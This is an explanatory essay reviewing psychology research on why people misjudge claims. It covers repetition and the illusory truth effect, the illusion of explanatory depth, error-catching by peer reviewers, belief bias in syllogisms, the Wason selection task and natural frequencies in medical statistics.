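Psychologists use "fluency" to mean both how easily something reads and the feeling that this ease produces. Most of the evidence on fluency and belief comes from experiments on repetition. People process a sentence more easily when they have seen it before, and they are then more likely to judge it true. This is called the illusory truth effect.

In a typical experiment, participants rate how interesting they find some true and false statements. They then judge the truth of a longer list that includes those statements. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, a 2026 analysis of response times, found that people read repeated statements faster and were also biased towards answering "true".

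Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, combined individual answers from 59 studies with 12,249 participants. *An overview of TED*, on the project's website, puts the average truth effect at 0.70 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.84), compared with about 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis. The new figure comes only from studies with published raw data, and the website presents it as an illustration, not a definitive estimate.

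The effect looks smaller in other units. On rating scales, repetition moves the average answer by about 8% of the scale. When people have to choose between "true" and "false", it raises the odds of "true" by a factor of 1.79, so the chance that someone judges a typical statement true rises from about 50% to about 65%. The effect also varies a lot between people. Judging by the spread the website reports, about one in five would show no effect or a reversed one. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues tested the same people five times over 33 days and found that these differences were fairly stable (*Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, 2025).

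It's less clear how the repetition effect applies to someone reading a whole document. Most of the experiments use trivia statements, repeated word for word in a single session. Lesche and Stump cite earlier work in which the effect appeared reliably only when people judged repeated and new statements together. People seem to notice when one statement is easier to process than those around it. A leaflet that is equally fluent throughout offers no such contrast, so the repetition studies are only indirect evidence that good prose makes false claims more convincing.

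### Does knowledge protect people?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew better. For example, hearing twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean could make the claim seem truer to someone who knows that the Pacific is. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects people only when they don't know the answer.

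They also compared two accounts of how this happens. In the first, people search their memory and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the second, they accept a statement if it feels fluent enough and search their memory only if it doesn't. The accounts' predictions differ most when people know the answer well. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of remembering that a claim is false, and guesses when neither memory nor fluency decides the matter. Suppose also that repetition raises her chance of accepting the claim on fluency alone from 10% to 30%. Repetition then makes her one percentage point more likely to call the claim true if memory comes first, and 19 points more likely if fluency does. The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first account better.

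*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. The researchers adjusted the memory-first and fluency-first models and found that the two explained seven existing datasets about equally well. They then ran an experiment with 198 people that included obviously implausible falsehoods. Repetition increased belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and in implausible ones by 0.17. Only the memory-first model fitted these results well.

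In a follow-up, 126 German students saw a hint before each statement. For example, some of them read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't before reading that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Relevant hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not detectably shrink the effect of repetition. The memory-first model again fit the data better than its rival, but this time neither fit well.

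Repetition's smaller effect on implausible claims might also come from how researchers measure belief. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) argue that repetition makes every statement seem truer by a similar amount, but that this changes few answers when nearly everyone is already sure. If repetition multiplies the odds of a "true" answer by 1.79, a claim that half of people accept gains about 14 percentage points, while a claim that 2% accept gains only 1.5.

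Both sides agree that repetition still has some effect when people know the answer. But knowledge matters far more than repetition in these experiments, so informed readers have most of the protection they need. Non-experts are more at risk because they know little that they could weigh against a claim that sounds familiar.

### Asking about accuracy at first reading

Rating statements for interest gives people no reason to ask whether they are true. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) had people judge the accuracy of statements when they first saw them. Repetition then no longer made false statements more believable when people knew the relevant facts, but it still did when they didn't. Bell et al. (2025) also found no illusory truth effect (greater belief in repeated statements) when they told people to focus on accuracy.

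Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, tried something similar with claims largely unknown to their participants. Some participants first saw the claims as questions, which weakened the effect of repetition but did not eliminate it.

A plausible reason for the limit is that asking "is this true?" prompts people to search their memory, which only helps if they already know something relevant. The question is still worth asking because it takes almost no effort. But in the prostate leaflet, the survival figures are correct and the error is in the inference, so a patient who asks the question about every sentence will probably accept the figures and miss the error.

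### Irrelevant neuroscience

A writer can also make a weak explanation more satisfying by adding irrelevant neuroscience. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know it. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which restates the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the logic.

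The 81 adults without training in neuroscience rated good explanations above bad ones, but they found bad explanations considerably more satisfying when these included irrelevant neuroscience. The same was true of 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and it was still true after a semester of teaching. Irrelevant neuroscience didn't make bad explanations more satisfying to a group of 48 experts, who even rated good explanations lower when these included needless neuroscience.

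Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found the effect in other sciences besides neuroscience. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant information about smaller parts or more basic processes, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

A schema seems a likelier reason than fluency, because a mention of frontal lobe circuitry makes a sentence harder to read. People may have learned that scientific explanations usually describe what happens one level down, so an explanation that does this looks complete to them. That expectation is usually reasonable, which would also explain why one course didn't remove it. The experts knew what the brain scans could and couldn't explain.

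### What do trained readers catch?

Two medical journals tested whether experts catch errors in their own field by planting errors in papers and sending the papers to the journals' peer reviewers, the researchers who advise editors on whether to publish. If readers missed errors only because they lacked expertise, these reviewers should catch nearly all of them.

Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the report and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. About 200 reviewers replied, and on average they identified roughly a third of the major errors. Two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

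| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors identified |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% |

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helped 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, find errors. They planted nine major errors in each of three papers. One group attended a workshop, another worked through a self-teaching package and a third received no training. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

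These low catch rates measure the share of errors that reviewers found, and a reviewer can reject a flawed paper without finding every error. One fatal flaw is good reason to stop and recommend rejection, and 59% of Baxt's reviewers did reject the paper. That figure would matter more to an editor deciding whether a paper is sound, while the catch rate would matter more to a reader deciding which sentences to believe. Neither team included a sound paper for comparison, so the studies can't show how often reviewers reject good work.

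Neither team gave its papers to non-experts, so these results don't show how much better the reviewers did than ordinary readers would have. Schroter's reviewers most often found the error of biased assignment, and most people wouldn't know why it matters how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Expertise clearly protected the neuroscientists in Weisberg's study too. But much of the problem remains after training. Like the people who answered the Moses question, the reviewers had the relevant knowledge, and they still missed most of the errors.

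Training may not make readers better at telling when they have misunderstood something. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both fields. The students said how confident they were that they could judge inferences from each text, and then took a test. The more expertise students had in a field, the less well their confidence matched their results in it. Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006), in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, point out that people cited this finding for almost 20 years as evidence that experts judge their own understanding worse than novices do, but the participants were students, not experts. The students could also tell which of the two fields they would do better in, even though they were bad at telling which texts in their own field they had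 misread.

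## How much do people understand of what they think they understand?

Many of the students who missed a contradiction in Glenberg's texts felt sure they had understood them. People also overrate their understanding of ordinary objects. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people thought they knew how things like zips and toilets work until they had to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. People who wrongly think they understand something have little reason to look closely at an explanation of it, or to ask anyone whether it's right.

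### Explaining a zip

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to learn how to use a seven-point scale. They then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, including a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation showing how each step causes the next, then rated their understanding again.

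Next, participants answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. For example, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) repeated the procedure with a manual air pump in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* and asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. Participants then rated their understanding again and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated how well they had understood the thing before reading the explanation, and then how well they understood it now.

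Most people can say that a zip's slider joins two rows of teeth on the way up and separates them on the way down. It is harder to explain why the teeth stay joined after the slider has passed. Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other. The slider brings the rows together at an angle, so that each bump slips into the hollow of a tooth in the other row. The rows are straight behind the slider, so the teeth have no room to tilt back out. On the way down, a wedge inside the slider forces the rows apart. Someone who has used zips for 40 years may never have wondered how they work, and might well believe a website that wrongly said the slider squeezes the teeth so hard that friction holds them together.

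Participants rated their understanding lower after they wrote their explanations. Using two of the original experiments, Johnson and colleagues calculated a drop of 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating after explaining would be higher than only about 31 out of 100 first ratings. The drop was moderate, so people still thought they understood something. But people explaining a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may get only one or two parts right, according to Keil (2010) in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*.

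Rozenblit and Keil tested other kinds of knowledge too. Ratings fell much less for film plots and for facts, such as the names of capital cities. Ratings for procedures, such as cooking pasta, did not fall.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons for the difference. A woman who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru can find out at once by trying to recall it. She has probably told friends about films and cooked pasta, so she has had practice at noticing what she doesn't know, but people seldom have to explain how a zip works. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, because each step has a mechanism of its own.

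Visible parts may add to the illusion, because people can work out some of a device's mechanism by looking at it and may mistake this for already knowing it. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts. But Zemla and Corral (2024) point out in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that those devices also tend to have fewer parts, so they may just be easier to understand.

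### What a thing does and how it works

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argue that much of the drop comes from an ambiguous question. Rozenblit and Keil had asked participants how well they felt they understood each thing. A person might rate his understanding of a zip as six because he knows what it is for, then as three after trying to describe the mechanism. Both ratings could be accurate, because they are about different kinds of understanding.

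To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave some of their 83 students the original wording and told the others to rate their knowledge of the physical and mechanical workings. All the students then explained how a zip and an air pump work. With the more specific wording, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zip. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the combined analysis appears to treat each student's ratings of the two objects as if they came from different people. The students also graded themselves, so the experiment can't show how good their explanations were.

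Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had hoped to improve those explanations by having some students first compare each object with similar ones. Students compared the zip with buttons, Velcro and staples, and often noted that all of these hold things together, but seldom said how. The comparison made the drop in their ratings larger.

Zemla and Corral tested the confusion between purpose and mechanism without asking for explanations. They had 329 students rate how well they understood 41 devices, from staplers to cars. Half saw a picture of each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed. Students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw the parts. The difference appeared for every device except a spray bottle. A second experiment used true-or-false questions instead of pictures. Students who answered questions about mechanisms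 then rated their understanding lower than those who answered questions about functions.

Confusing function with mechanism probably isn't the whole explanation. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides, which have no function, though it may have been slightly smaller (p < .07). Their participants had also seen an example of a detailed mechanical explanation before giving their first ratings. Alter and colleagues reduced the illusion by asking how a pen's parts enable it to work, and attributed the result to how abstractly people think about the pen.

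Even if the confusion accounts for much of the drop, it can still mislead someone checking a claim. A man may know that a PSA test is meant to find cancer early, and therefore feel that he understands screening. But the error in the prostate leaflet is about how earlier diagnosis changes survival rates, and knowing the test's purpose doesn't help him notice it.

### Borrowed knowledge and quick impressions

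People also seem to mistake others' knowledge for their own. Zemla and Corral describe experiments in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better if they were told that scientists understood it. Being able to look things up on the internet has a similar effect. In daily life this mistake may do little harm, since someone who can phone a plumber doesn't need to know how a toilet works. It matters more when they have to decide whether the plumber's diagnosis is right.

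Even people who know that they don't understand something may overestimate how well anyone else understands it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) calls this the illusion of explanatory completeness. The paper argues that scientists are prone to such illusions too, partly because a model that predicts well can seem to explain why something happens.

Education may also lead people to overestimate what they understand. Gaviria and Corredor cite research by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Someone who studied physics 20 years ago may therefore be more overconfident about a physics claim than someone who never studied physics.

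People may also overestimate their understanding because they judge it by quick impressions, such as how familiar something feels. In one experiment, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, even though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". Rhodes and colleagues found that, after reading a flawed scientific report, people who tend to go with their first intuition reported greater understanding than more reflective people did.

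Gaviria and Corredor tested whether having less capacity for careful thought makes the illusion worse. They asked 262 students how well they understood events in their country's history, and made some answer under time pressure while holding dot patterns and syllables in memory. This had no direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory tasks did have a larger illusion, but this result came from unplanned analyses, and poor memory scores might just mean that a student wasn't trying very hard.

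### Does explaining reveal a particular gap?

Trying to explain how one thing works can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things. Researchers usually assume that people who try to explain a zip notice what they don't know about zips. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by having 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the other five. In later experiments the effect extended to other subjects, and people who had tried to explain how a zip works reported knowing less about how snow forms.

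People often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, even if nothing has happened in between. Earlier experiments on whether the effect spreads to other topics had no comparison group to rule this out. Meyers and colleagues added one in their second and third experiments, in which some participants copied out a text instead of explaining anything. They preregistered all three of their experiments, committing to their plans in advance, and concluded from each that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things.

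The basic finding has therefore held up well. Researchers have found the illusion in adults and, beginning with *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), in children. They have found it for subjects ranging from household devices to public policy. But the interpretation has changed. If failing to explain a zip makes someone doubt his knowledge of snow, he may also be doubting things he does understand, so the lower rating doesn't show that he has found the limits of his knowledge of snow.

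### Small pieces or mistaken theories?

Psychologists disagree about what people have in their heads instead of detailed explanations. Andrea diSessa, a physicist turned education researcher, argued that untrained people's knowledge of physics consists of many small intuitions, which he called "knowledge in pieces". These intuitions come from everyday experience and feel too obvious to need an explanation. Examples include the ideas that more effort produces a bigger result, that motion dies away by itself, and that things have a stronger effect when they are closer. Different situations bring different intuitions to mind, and the intuitions can contradict each other.

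These intuitions are often right, but people also apply them where they don't belong. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. But a fire feels hotter up close, so it seems natural to think that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun.

The rival view is that people hold mistaken but fairly coherent theories. Carey argues in *Cognitive Science and Science Education* that students arrive with schemas that differ from the scientific theories they are meant to learn, so teachers have to replace the old schemas as well as supply new ones. A common example is the belief that a moving object contains a store of force and stops when the force runs out. Someone who applies this belief to golf balls, bicycles and rockets has something like a theory of motion.

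Evidence supports both views. Shtulman and Legare (2020) asked adults to judge scientific statements such as "air has weight" as quickly as they could. People's theories about the subject predicted their speed and accuracy three to five times better than how often the words occur together did. But the study compared theories with word associations, not with diSessa's intuitions.

Keil describes contradictions in people's beliefs that a coherent theory would rule out. For example, a child may insist that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins can't fly. Keil thinks people have broad expectations about what kinds of cause operate in a subject, but that their more specific beliefs are full of gaps.

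The two views make different predictions about which errors a non-expert will notice. If people have coherent theories, their mistakes should be consistent. Someone who believes in stored force should accept the false claim that a golf ball stops when its force runs out, and reject the correct claim that a puck can glide at constant speed with no force acting on it. Changing the example wouldn't do much to prevent either mistake.

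If diSessa is right that knowledge comes in pieces, the same person might catch an error in one setting and miss it in another. A reader who is thinking about how fires feel hotter up close may accept that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, but reject it when reminded that Australians celebrate Christmas in summer. The reader already knew this but hadn't thought of it. Testing a claim on several different examples should therefore help more than it would if people's knowledge were unified.

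Both kinds of error should be less common where people have seen the causes operate. The psychologist Harold Kelley suggested that common sense is most reliable about events that last minutes to days and involve a few people face to face, and less reliable about very small or very large processes. *The People versus Behavioral Science* (Reinders Folmer, Kuiper and van Rooij, 2026) asked 3,326 people what made others follow Covid-19 rules. Their combined answers broadly matched the evidence, although they overestimated how much each factor mattered. Averaging may have cancelled out many individual mistakes, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant understood compliance well.

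### A wrong physics lesson

In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) tested what happens when an explanation agrees with a common misconception. They made two videos of just over two minutes each, with the same visuals, narrator and examples. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate and that a golf ball stops because of friction. The other claimed that moving objects store force and that the ball stops when that force runs out.

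The viewers were 149 first-year students training to be primary school teachers. Most had not taken physics in their last three years of school. Before and after the video, they took a test in which some answers were correct and others followed from the misconception. They also rated statements such as "I understand what force means in physics" on a scale from 1 (totally agree) to 5 (totally disagree).

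| Average score | Misconception video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they understood (1 is strongest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Misconception answers, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.34, then 0.65 | 0.33, then 0.35 |
| Correct answers, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.48, then 0.50 | 0.45, then 0.63 |

The misconception video nearly doubled students' misconception scores, yet they felt they understood just as much. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected them to feel they understood more.

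This comes close to testing whether students can check a video's claims, because one of the statements they rated was that the video was scientifically correct. But Kulgemeyer and Wittwer averaged that rating with nine other items, so we can't tell what share of students noticed the video was wrong. The students had no warning that it might be, and they may have trusted it because it was part of a university study. People who watch such videos at home don't seem especially suspicious either. A popular German video claiming that a car "has got a lot of force" had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes by June 2021.

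Students who saw the wrong video chose many more misconception answers but no fewer correct ones, which also bears on the dispute about theories. If they had replaced one coherent theory with another, they should have chosen fewer correct answers. The scores fit better with students adding new intuitions to their old ones, though those who knew little physics may also have been guessing.

### Explaining a policy

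Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman (2013) suspected that people hold extreme political views partly because they think they understand policies better than they do. They asked people to explain in detail how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. According to their summary, quoted in Kling's blog post *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, and their positions became more moderate. Neither change occurred when people listed reasons for their views instead. In another experiment, people who explained a policy donated less to groups campaigning on the issue.

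Listing reasons may leave the illusion of understanding intact because people can do it without thinking about how the policy works. Someone can support cap and trade because they worry about the climate, without asking how a company would buy a permit or what would happen if it didn't.

The effect on people's positions has been harder to replicate than the effect on their confidence. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, report three preregistered attempts to repeat the experiments. People again said they understood the policies less after explaining them, but their positions did not become reliably more moderate. This makes sense if their positions rest mainly on their values. Even if explaining did make people more moderate, it wouldn't necessarily make their views more accurate.

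### Knowing whom to ask

Keil accepts that ordinary people's theories are full of gaps, but he doesn't think the gaps leave people helpless. Scientists have gaps too, and they manage by relying on each other. Most researchers who study the mind with brain scanners know little about how the signals become images, but they know which specialists understand this and have good reason to trust them. They also know whose claims about the brain to ignore, such as an astrologer's.

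In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil argues that ordinary people combine a rough outline of how the world works with an ability to judge and use other people's knowledge. Keil, Stein and colleagues add in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2008) that adults have a strong sense of who is likely to know what. Someone who can't explain how a toilet works still knows to call a plumber and not an electrician, because that takes only a very rough idea of toilets.

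But a rough idea can also lead people to the wrong expert. The man with the prostate leaflet would probably take it to a doctor, because it is about cancer. But the mistake is statistical, and most of the gynaecologists Gigerenzer tested got a similar medical statistic badly wrong before he trained them. Knowing the right field also doesn't tell him which of two specialists to believe when they disagree. Philosophers have proposed formal criteria for making that choice.

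A non-expert also has to notice that he needs help before he can ask for it, and the illusion of understanding makes this less likely. Trying to explain the subject may help him notice. In earlier experiments by Meyers and colleagues, people who had failed to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, moved their opinions further towards a consensus when it came from economists than when it came from the public. The same happened after they tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off.

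### Does explaining first make people better checkers?

None of these experiments measured whether people catch more errors after trying to explain something. They mostly measured confidence, and lower confidence could make someone reject sound claims more often, as well as flawed ones.

The checker in the earlier example catches 60% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Suppose that explaining makes her more suspicious of everything but no better at telling sound outputs from flawed ones. In a standard statistical model, lowering her trust by half a standard deviation would raise her catch rate to about 77% and her false alarm rate to about 22%. If 10 of 100 outputs were flawed, she would catch about two more flawed outputs and wrongly flag about ten or eleven more sound ones. This would be worthwhile only if missing a flaw did at least about six times as much harm as a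 false alarm.

A failed explanation is also weak evidence that a verdict is wrong. In the 1690s Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton whether someone was most likely to roll at least one six with 6 dice, at least two with 12, or at least three with 18. Newton correctly calculated that the first was most likely (the chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%). But according to Shiffrin and colleagues, his verbal explanation was wrong and would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

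Explaining could still improve checking when people have something to learn from. Meyers and colleagues cite evidence that explaining a topic often teaches people more than reading the material twice and helps them find subtle rules. A man who wrote out how early detection is supposed to reduce deaths might notice that the leaflet leaves out how many men died. But he would have to know enough to look for that number, and someone who didn't could write a confident explanation that repeats the leaflet's mistake.

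Asking people to explain first seems more useful for getting them to seek help than for helping them find errors on their own. In the experiments, explaining lowered people's confidence fairly reliably, and the results with economists suggest that it doesn't make people equally receptive to everyone.

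## Does abstraction help or hinder judgment?

To explain how a zip works, people have to move from a general idea to particular parts. Advice on checking arguments often tells readers to do the opposite, by ignoring the subject and looking at the logic. Whether that helps depends on the kind of abstraction. Psychologists call an argument abstract if it has letters in place of a subject, a statistic abstract if it is a percentage instead of a count of people, and a thought abstract if it concerns the purpose of an action instead of its details.

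### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the conclusion follows. Evans, Barston and Pollard measured it in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983) using syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. They told students at Plymouth Polytechnic to assume the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

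The table shows the four kinds of argument in slightly simplified wording, with cigarettes as the topic. The percentages are the shares of students who accepted each kind, averaged over all topics. The three experiments had 24, 64 and 32 students.

| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Yes | 92% | 86% | 91% |
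| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | Yes | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | No | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The argument in the second row is valid. If some cigarettes are cheap and nothing addictive is cheap, those cigarettes can't be addictive. The argument in the third row has the same premises and a true conclusion, but it is invalid, because the premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

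When the conclusion was unbelievable, students correctly rejected about 90% of the invalid arguments but also wrongly rejected 38% to 54% of the valid ones. When it was believable, they rejected 8% of the invalid arguments in the first experiment and about a third in the other two. In the first experiment they also rejected 8% of the valid arguments, so validity made no difference to their verdicts on believable conclusions.

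Evans and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the bias. Students did about as well when the premises were buried in an 80-word passage as when they stood alone. In the third experiment, students were told twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but the bias remained.

The researchers also recorded students explaining their answers or thinking aloud. When the argument was valid but its conclusion unbelievable, students who mentioned both premises were right 79% of the time across the three experiments, compared with 31% for the others. When the argument was invalid but its conclusion believable, the figures were 34% and 26%. Students who talked about the premises were much more willing to accept a valid argument for something they doubted, but only slightly better at rejecting an invalid argument for something they believed. This doesn't show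 that considering the premises improved their judgment, since some students may have decided first and found reasons afterwards.

In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations for why logic affects people's judgments more when the conclusion is unbelievable. People may examine the logic only of conclusions they disbelieve. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and accept one that is merely compatible with the premises. The second explanation would account for the students who considered both premises and still accepted a bad argument. Most current theories treat belief bias as a conflict between fast and slow thinking, according to *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*.

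Outside the laboratory, people have some reason to reject a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, because at least one of its premises is probably false. They have no such reason to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true.

One way to expose a bad argument is to keep its form and change its subject. The argument in the third row has the same form as "No dogs are cats. Some animals are cats. Therefore, some dogs are not animals." The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the form is invalid. Evans and colleagues didn't test this method, and finding a suitable example takes some ingenuity. But their students were good at noticing when an unbelievable conclusion didn't follow, and the method relies on that skill.

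### Do familiar subjects make people more logical?

A familiar subject often led students astray in syllogisms, but it helps in the selection task, a well-known puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants have to choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

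The cards to turn over are A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 2 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to go with even numbers too. Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that 4% of participants chose the right pair, while 46% chose A and 2 and 33% chose only A. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) analysed hundreds of such experiments and confirmed that people tend to overlook a card that could prove the rule false.

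Many of the claims people need to check have the same form. For example, an advertisement might say that everyone who takes a certain supplement recovers from a cold within three days. To test the claim, a reader should ask whether people who took the supplement recovered in that time, and whether people who were still ill on the fourth day had taken it. Stories about people who recovered quickly can't refute the claim, however many there are.

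In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer had to be over the legal age. About 75% of participants solved this version, according to Nautilus, a science magazine. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker's age and the teenager's drink, but don't need to check the adult's drink or the cola drinker's age.

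Familiar or realistic material does not always help people reason well. *Psychology Classics*, from Psychology in Action, recounts that Griggs and Cox also gave Americans two realistic rules, about travel and postage, that had helped British participants, and found no such benefit. The postage rule drew on a British practice of charging less for unsealed letters. Perhaps the Americans had no experience of people breaking such a rule.

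Specific memories can't be the whole explanation either, since few participants have worked as police officers. Psychology in Action describes a later view that people use knowledge more general than their memories but less general than formal logic. For example, Cheng and Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people have a schema for permission, in which anyone who wants to do something must first meet a condition. Someone who recognizes a rule as this kind knows to look for people who acted without meeting the condition.

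The bar version may be easier because of its task as well as its familiar subject. People given the cards have to find out whether a rule is true, while people in the role of police officer take the rule for granted and look for anyone breaking it. A reader checking a scientific claim usually faces the same task as the people given the cards.

Familiar content helps when it reminds people of cases that would break a rule, but does harm when it only reminds them that the conclusion is true. A non-expert reading about an unfamiliar disease may know enough to find the conclusion plausible without knowing what a counterexample would look like.

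### Telling a proof from a failed proof

Judging mathematical proofs tests whether people can follow an argument's form when they can't rely on the truth of its conclusion. Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates who were studying mathematics or preparing to teach it. The interviewers showed them four arguments by other students for the theorem that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then *n* is a multiple of 3. The theorem is true, but only one of the arguments proved it.

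One of the failed proofs in effect proved the converse of the theorem. If *n* is a multiple of 3, it equals 3*m* for some whole number *m*, so *n*² is 9*m*², which is also a multiple of 3. Each step is correct, so a student who checks only the algebra will find nothing wrong.

Selden and Selden asked eight students to judge whether four arguments were proofs. At first, 46% of the students' verdicts were right, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. After they reconsidered the arguments during the interview, 81% were right, though a student who rejected all four would have been right 75% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from growing suspicion, since an interviewer who keeps asking about an argument gives the impression that something is wrong with it. With so few students, the percentages are also very rough. Still, the students had described themselves as careful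 readers of proofs, and Selden and Selden concluded that such descriptions are little indication of whether someone can judge a proof.

Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged whether short arguments were proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time than the mathematicians looking at formulas and a smaller share looking at the words around them. But words such as "suppose" and "therefore" show what the writer is assuming and what is supposed to follow. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that they were working out the unstated reason one line followed from another.

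These eye movements don't explain how the mathematicians knew what to look for, and a student who copied them wouldn't gain that knowledge. The mathematicians also sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was valid, even though the arguments were short. Mathematics has unusually clear standards of proof, so experts in other subjects probably disagree at least as often.

### Percentages and counts of people

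Students who accept the backwards proof confuse "if *n*² is a multiple of 3, *n* is too" with its reverse. Many of the gynaecologists Gigerenzer studied seem to have made a similar mistake about mammograms, confusing the chance that a woman with breast cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has breast cancer.

In another version of their problem, 1% of women have a disease. The test detects it in 80% of those who have it, but also comes back positive for 9.6% of those who don't. To find the chance that a woman with a positive result is ill, one divides the share of women who are ill and test positive by the share who test positive:

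(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The answer is about 8%. The problem is much easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results are ill.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They make the problem easier because they already include how common the disease is, so readers don't have to multiply by 1% and 99%. The counts help only if they all come from the same group of people. A leaflet could correctly say that 80 of 100 ill women and 96 of 1,000 healthy women test positive, but a reader would still have to work out how many ill and healthy women there are in a typical group.

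Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students a set of 15 such problems. The students reached the right answer by correct reasoning in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 articles and found lower rates, about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. By the second estimate, natural frequencies make people about six times as likely to succeed, but about three quarters still fail.

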